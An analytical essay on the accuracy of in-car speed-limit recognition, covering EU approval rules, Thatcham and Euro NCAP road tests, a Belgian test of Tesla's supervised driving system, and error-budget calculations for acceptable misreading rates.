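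The argument for early release works only if the system is safer than the driving it replaces. Releasing a car early would prevent injuries if it were as safe as a careful driver, but not if it were only as safe as the average driver. The argument also doesn't require a carmaker to release the car for all conditions at once. If the recogniser works in clear weather but fails in fog, the carmaker can exclude fog from the operational design domain and still prevent injuries on clear days.

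Many people say they would use an automated vehicle only if it were safer than a competent and careful driver. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports a December 2024 survey of 1,000 people, representative of the United Kingdom. Only 3.7 per cent said they would use a vehicle slightly less safe than such a driver. The share rose to 36.8 per cent for one equally safe, 56.5 per cent for one slightly safer, and about three in four for one much safer. If people act as they answered, little more than a third would use a car that only matches the legal standard of a competent and careful driver, so it would prevent fewer injuries than if more people used it.

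In the workshops, some of this reluctance seemed to come from the wording. Participants accepted "careful and competent" once they understood that it meant better than average. Before that, some had taken it to describe about half of all drivers, while others wanted cars to be better than the top 5 per cent. Many also assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided every incident described to them, which is much stricter than the intended legal test. One person, however, argued that people forgive human drivers some accidents and should give automated cars the same chance.

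People also underestimate how much harm human drivers cause. Suraci reports that respondents guessed an average of 11,402 people killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023, when the official figure was 29,711. People who knew the real figure might place more value on a modest improvement over human driving, though the survey didn't test this. DG Cities, the consultancy that ran the survey, discusses the results as a way to build support for automated vehicles, and people who say yes in a questionnaire may be less willing to get into the car. The questions were also about safety in general, so the answers don't show whether people would accept a car that reads signs in fog only as well as they do.

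## What regulators and road tests demand

For a new car to be approved in the European Union, its speed assistance must give the correct limit for at least 90 per cent of a 400 km test drive. The requirement doesn't apply in fog, in blinding sun or when a branch covers the sign. British testers have since driven three cars with such systems on ordinary roads. All three gave the correct limit for more than 90 per cent of the distance, but one got about a quarter of the speed-limit changes wrong.

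### The European approval test

The European Commission requires sign tests and a longer road drive. For the sign tests, a laboratory chooses at least three different signs that show a number and whose positions are not in the car's map. The car passes if it displays the right limit for every sign no later than 2 seconds after passing it, which is 28 m at 50 km/h. The laboratory also tests at least three signs that imply a limit without stating it, such as the end of a restriction.

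A test with three signs can reliably identify only the worst systems. A system that misreads one in five numbered signs would still read all three correctly about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

The road drive covers 400 km, though the laboratory and manufacturer can agree to stop after 300 km if the score has settled. Urban roads, other ordinary roads and motorways must each make up at least a quarter of the distance, and at least 15 per cent must be driven in the dark. The car must have the correct limit for 90 per cent of the whole distance and for 80 per cent on each type of road. The 2-second rule applies to the sign tests, but on the road drive the car only has to adopt a new limit within a "reasonable distance" of where it begins.

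On a route with 100 km of urban road, 100 km of other ordinary road and 200 km of motorway, a car can therefore show the wrong limit for 40 km and pass, if 20 km of the errors are on each of the first two types of road and it makes no mistakes on the motorway. There is no separate minimum score for driving in the dark. On a route with 60 km of night driving, a car could be wrong for 40 of them and still pass, provided it made no mistakes by day and the errors were spread over the three types of road.

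The requirements apply only if the signs meet national standards, have no significant damage and aren't even partly covered by leaves, snow or dirt. The camera must have a clear view of the sign for at least one second. The requirements exclude direct blinding sunlight and any weather that affects the visibility of signs, such as fog, heavy rain or snow. The same conditions apply to the road drive, so a stretch whose speed limit depends on a sign behind a branch appears not to count.

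The rule excludes fog but does not define it by visibility in metres. A sign 46 m away keeps about 84 per cent of its contrast when visibility is 800 m, but only about a quarter when visibility is 100 m. The rule treats both conditions as "fog", so approval sets no tolerated range of visibility for carmakers.

A system that detects a blocked sensor must show the driver a failure warning, but the Commission exempts temporary causes such as sun glare.

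### Where the 90 per cent comes from

An earlier version of the test was stricter. The European Commission's draft *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/...* (2020) required a car to give the correct limit both for 90 per cent of the distance and after 90 per cent of the signs it passed. It allowed no more than two false readings (cases where the car took a limit from an object or a sign that didn't apply) per 100 km. The final rule dropped the requirement for signs passed and the limit on false readings, but added the 80 per cent minimum for each type of road.

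The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, had wanted higher figures. Its *Response to the draft delegated act on Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA)* (2020) called for a system that drivers would accept. ETSC proposed that the system give the correct limit after passing 99 per cent of signs that show a number, and for 95 per cent of implied and conditional limits. It also wanted the limit to be correct over 95 per cent of the distance driven. Its main reason, given in *Justification of the Changes to the draft Commission Delegated Act*, was that drivers annoyed by errors switch the system off. In a presentation, ETSC added that the true rate could be far below 90 per cent because the test leaves out damaged and covered signs.

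The Commission's explanation is in a memorandum attached to the final text, the Council of the European Union's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 23.6.2021* (2021). According to the memorandum, participants in the consultation brought up the level of the performance requirements, which could be particularly hard to meet for implied limits. That may be why the Commission dropped the requirement for signs passed, though the memorandum doesn't link the two. It gives no reason for choosing 90 per cent.

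None of these documents derives the figure from a tolerated number of injuries. The Commission did use estimates of safety benefit in a separate decision to rule out systems that only display the speed limit, which are about 20 per cent less effective because drivers miss visual alerts. For accuracy, its stated concern was annoyance to drivers. The draft preamble, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/...* (2020), called for "ambitious requirements" to limit false warnings. The final preamble keeps the aim but drops that phrase.

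Human performance doesn't explain the figure either. The Commission wrote that the tests should ensure a system "does not exceed the capability of an average human driver" in interpreting speed limits, which presumably means that the tests shouldn't demand more than an average driver can do. British law, by contrast, uses the careful and competent driver as a minimum standard for automated vehicles. The Commission cites no measurement of what an average driver can do. In the American eye-tracking experiment described earlier, drivers knew the limit after passing about 80 per cent of signs, but this can't be converted into a share of distance.

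### Accuracy by distance and by event

Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, compared the two ways of counting in 2026. Its team spent more than three weeks driving an MG ZS, a BMW i5 and a Tesla Model Y over a little more than 4,500 miles (about 7,200 km), according to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*. They recorded the share of distance with the correct limit on display, as the European test does. They also recorded event-based accuracy, the share of speed-limit changes after which the car showed the correct limit. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that the team didn't count delays of up to 2 seconds as errors.

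| Car | Correct by distance | Correct by event | Length of an average error, as a share of the average distance between changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% | 34% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% | about 12% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% | 17% |

The last column isn't Thatcham's. It follows from the other two, and an invented route shows how. Suppose a car drives 400 km and meets 100 changes of limit, one every 4 km on average. It misses 26 of them, and each time it shows the wrong limit for 1.3 km until another sign or the map corrects it. By event, it is right 74 per cent of the time. The errors add up to 26 × 1.3 = 33.8 km, so by distance it is right about 92 per cent of the time. In general:

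share of distance wrong = share of changes missed × (average length of an error / average distance between changes)

On the invented route, that is 0.26 × 1.3/4, or about 8.5 per cent. The MG was wrong for 8.7 per cent of the distance and at 25.7 per cent of the changes, so an average error lasted about a third of the distance between two changes. The Tesla missed more changes than the BMW but seems to have corrected its errors sooner. The calculation assumes that every error begins at a real change of limit. If a car also switches to a wrong limit between changes, its errors are more frequent and shorter than the table suggests.

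Scoring by distance gives little weight to errors where limits change often. A 30 km/h zone 300 m long makes up less than 0.1 per cent of a 400 km route, so missing it barely lowers a car's score. If the score instead counts each limit change equally and the route has 100 of them, the same miss lowers it by one percentage point. Pedestrians are also more common in such a zone than beside a motorway, where one correct reading can earn 50 km of credit. Distance is still a reasonable measure of how long a driver has false information, since a wrong limit that lasts 10 km gives more opportunity for harm than one that lasts 200 m. A regulator therefore has good reason to require both measures, as the Commission's draft did.

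Neither score reflects the size of an error. Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, Yousif Al-Ani, told Auto Express that the Tesla was usually off by 10 mph when it was wrong, while the BMW was off by much more. The car with the best scores may have made the most dangerous individual errors. All three cars also displayed limits that don't exist in Britain, including 5 and 100 mph. If cruise control adopts such a reading, the car can brake or accelerate hard for no reason. In *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, Awan (2026) quotes Al-Ani's proposal to filter out any reading that isn't a legal limit in the country. This would block a 100 mph reading but not a 30 mph sign misread as 50.

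The Tesla had particular trouble with LED signs and with country roads, where its map data was poorer. Adding map data doesn't guarantee a good result. Euro NCAP, the European organisation that rates car safety, says the hybrid MG ZS combines map data with the camera, yet the ZS that Thatcham tested had the lowest scores. The published results don't separate fog, rain, glare or darkness, so they can't show how many errors came from poor visibility.

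Al-Ani thinks the minimum should probably be 90 per cent by event. Of the three cars, only the BMW would pass, by 0.3 percentage points. His argument, like ETSC's, is based on what drivers will put up with before they switch the system off, not on a calculation of harm.

### How Euro NCAP scores speed-limit information

Euro NCAP's earlier check didn't separate good systems from poor ones. Its engineers drove each car for 60 miles on mixed roads and then tested it on a track. Autocar reports that they rated speed assistance "adequate" in both the MG ZS and the BMW 5 Series, whose rating also covers the i5. Thatcham later found that the MG missed more than twice as many speed-limit changes as the i5.

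The current test is much longer and scores both distance and events. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) requires a laboratory to drive each car for at least 2,000 km in three to five countries, with at least 10 per cent of the distance at night. A car earns 2 points if it shows the correct limit for more than 80 per cent of the distance, and 2 more if its event score meets a separate threshold. The November 2024 version, Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* (2024), set the event threshold at 80 per cent. The July 2026 version gives it as "> 80 -10%", which probably means that 70 per cent is now enough. Thatcham's MG would have failed with a threshold of 80 per cent but passed with one of 70, if the two organisations counted events in the same way.

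Euro NCAP counts an event whenever the legal limit or the displayed limit changes, so a car that reads a false limit off a lorry adds an error to its record. This restores something like the limit on false readings that the Commission dropped. A new reading is correct only if it appears within about 2 seconds before or after the real change, so switching too early is also an error. However, the event score covers only the kinds of speed limit that the manufacturer claims its system can handle.

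At least 60 per cent of the route in each country is motorway or similar road and only 5 to 10 per cent is urban, so the distance score reflects very little driving on the streets where a wrong limit endangers pedestrians. The protocol sets a minimum share for night driving but none for rain or fog. Elsewhere in the scoring, a car can earn 0.4 points for showing the correct limit on roads with a lower limit in the wet, but this tests whether it applies the lower limit, not whether it can read the sign through rain.

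Accuracy is also worth only 4 of the 40 points for vehicle assistance, while cruise control that adopts the detected limit, with or without the driver's confirmation, is worth up to 8. A car could therefore gain more points for acting on its readings than it loses for getting them wrong. Giving the 8 points only to cars that pass both accuracy thresholds would prevent this.

### Tesla's supervised system

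Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) steers, brakes and chooses the speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. The Dutch authority RDW approved it in April 2026, and Belgium and several other countries followed. *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, describes a test in which Johanna.be, a group that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety, drove about 400 km with the system over three days in July.

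The car exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h stretches that the group tested around Brussels, averaging 44 km/h. With the 1 s delay and 3 m/s² of braking used throughout, a car needs about 20 m to stop from 30 km/h and 37 m from 44 km/h. The system also tried to overtake cyclists on streets where that is forbidden, but the group found it cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists, often giving way to them unprompted.

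In many of the cases the headline calls misreading, the car had read the sign correctly. Its screen showed that it had recognised the 30 sign, but often gave 50 as the limit. Better images or a better classifier wouldn't correct that error, because it arises when the software decides which limit applies. The error also conflicts with the European Commission's principle, in the preamble to the speed-assistance rule, that a real sign showing a number should always take precedence over other information in the car. It also makes the driver a less effective safeguard, because a driver who missed the sign and checks the screen will see the wrong limit.

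Tesla didn't respond to Reuters' requests for comment. According to a study it had published earlier in September, cars using the system don't speed excessively and match the traffic around them. A car could match the surrounding traffic and still drive at 44 in a 30 zone if the other cars were also driving at 44. RDW replied that it would consider the group's report in its monitoring, and that conclusions need a thorough evaluation of the context. A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry stressed that the driver "remains 100% responsible". The group chose its own roads and has a position on the subject, so its results are poor evidence of how often the error occurs across Europe, but better evidence that it recurs in one kind of zone. Reuters reported that an EU-wide vote on the system could take place on 6 October.

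In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation of the same system in October 2024, after four reported crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian. The inquiry is about crashes, so it doesn't measure how well the cars read speed limit signs in fog. It is still relevant to the boundary of the tolerated range, because the agency set out to examine whether the system detects poor visibility and responds appropriately. The European speed-assistance test doesn't require a system to do either.

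### What an error budget would ask

The thresholds in use and the main proposals differ by a factor of up to 30 in the share of events a car may get wrong.

| Source | Correct by distance | Correct by event |
|---|---|---|
| EU approval test | 90%, and 80% on each type of road | no requirement |
| Commission's 2020 draft | 90% | 90% |
| ETSC's 2020 proposal | 95% | 99% for numbered signs, 95% for others |
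| Euro NCAP, July 2026 | 80% | probably 70% |
| Thatcham's engineer | no figure | 90% |

An error budget for speed limits works like the earlier calculation for stop signs. Take an automated car that meets 20 changes of limit an hour and may cause 10⁻⁷ injuries an hour through wrong limits. Suppose one error in ten gives a limit that is dangerously high, and one in 10,000 of those leads to an injury. With these invented figures, the permitted error rate is

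10⁻⁷ / (20 × 0.1 × 0.0001) = 0.0005

or 1 change in 2,000. The BMW, the best car in Thatcham's test, missed about 1 in 10, which is almost 200 times as many. Even the 99 per cent that ETSC proposed would allow 20 times too many errors. The input for injuries is little more than a guess, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of 200 to make a 90 per cent threshold adequate for a car that drives itself.

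If a driver supervises the car and corrects nine errors in ten, the permitted error rate rises to 1 in 200. A driver who trusts the display will correct fewer errors, so the permitted rate would have to be lower.

When a system only warns the driver, a wrong limit does harm only if they follow it. A 90 per cent threshold would fit the same budget only if drivers followed a dangerously high limit at most once in every 200 times the car displayed one. That is plausible on a familiar road with clear signs, but much less so at night in an unfamiliar town. A missed warning does no more harm than having no speed assistance, so the budget has to count misleading limits separately from missing ones, which none of the thresholds in the table does.

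For a warning function, the larger loss may come from drivers who switch it off. If a system shows the correct limit after 74 per cent of speed-limit changes and half of drivers leave it on, drivers get a correct limit after 37 per cent of all changes. If a better system is right after 90 per cent and four in five drivers leave it on, the figure is 72 per cent. The shares of drivers in these examples are invented, and real ones are scarce. ETSC cites 2020 data from more than 100,000 users of a TomTom navigation app. Of those who had turned on the audible speed warning, 30 per cent turned it off again, but the data doesn't show whether errors were the reason. The Commission's rule requires manufacturers to report how much of the time or distance people drive with speed assistance switched off. Comparing those reports with event-based accuracy would directly test whether drivers switch off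 less accurate systems more often.

The length of the tests also limits what they can show. If a 400 km drive includes 100 changes and the car gets all of them right, its true error rate could still be as high as 3 per cent by the rule of three. Euro NCAP's 2,000 km would include about 500 changes at the same spacing, and a drive without errors would lower that limit to 0.6 per cent. Showing that a car misses no more than 1 in 2,000 takes 6,000 changes without an error, or 24,000 km.
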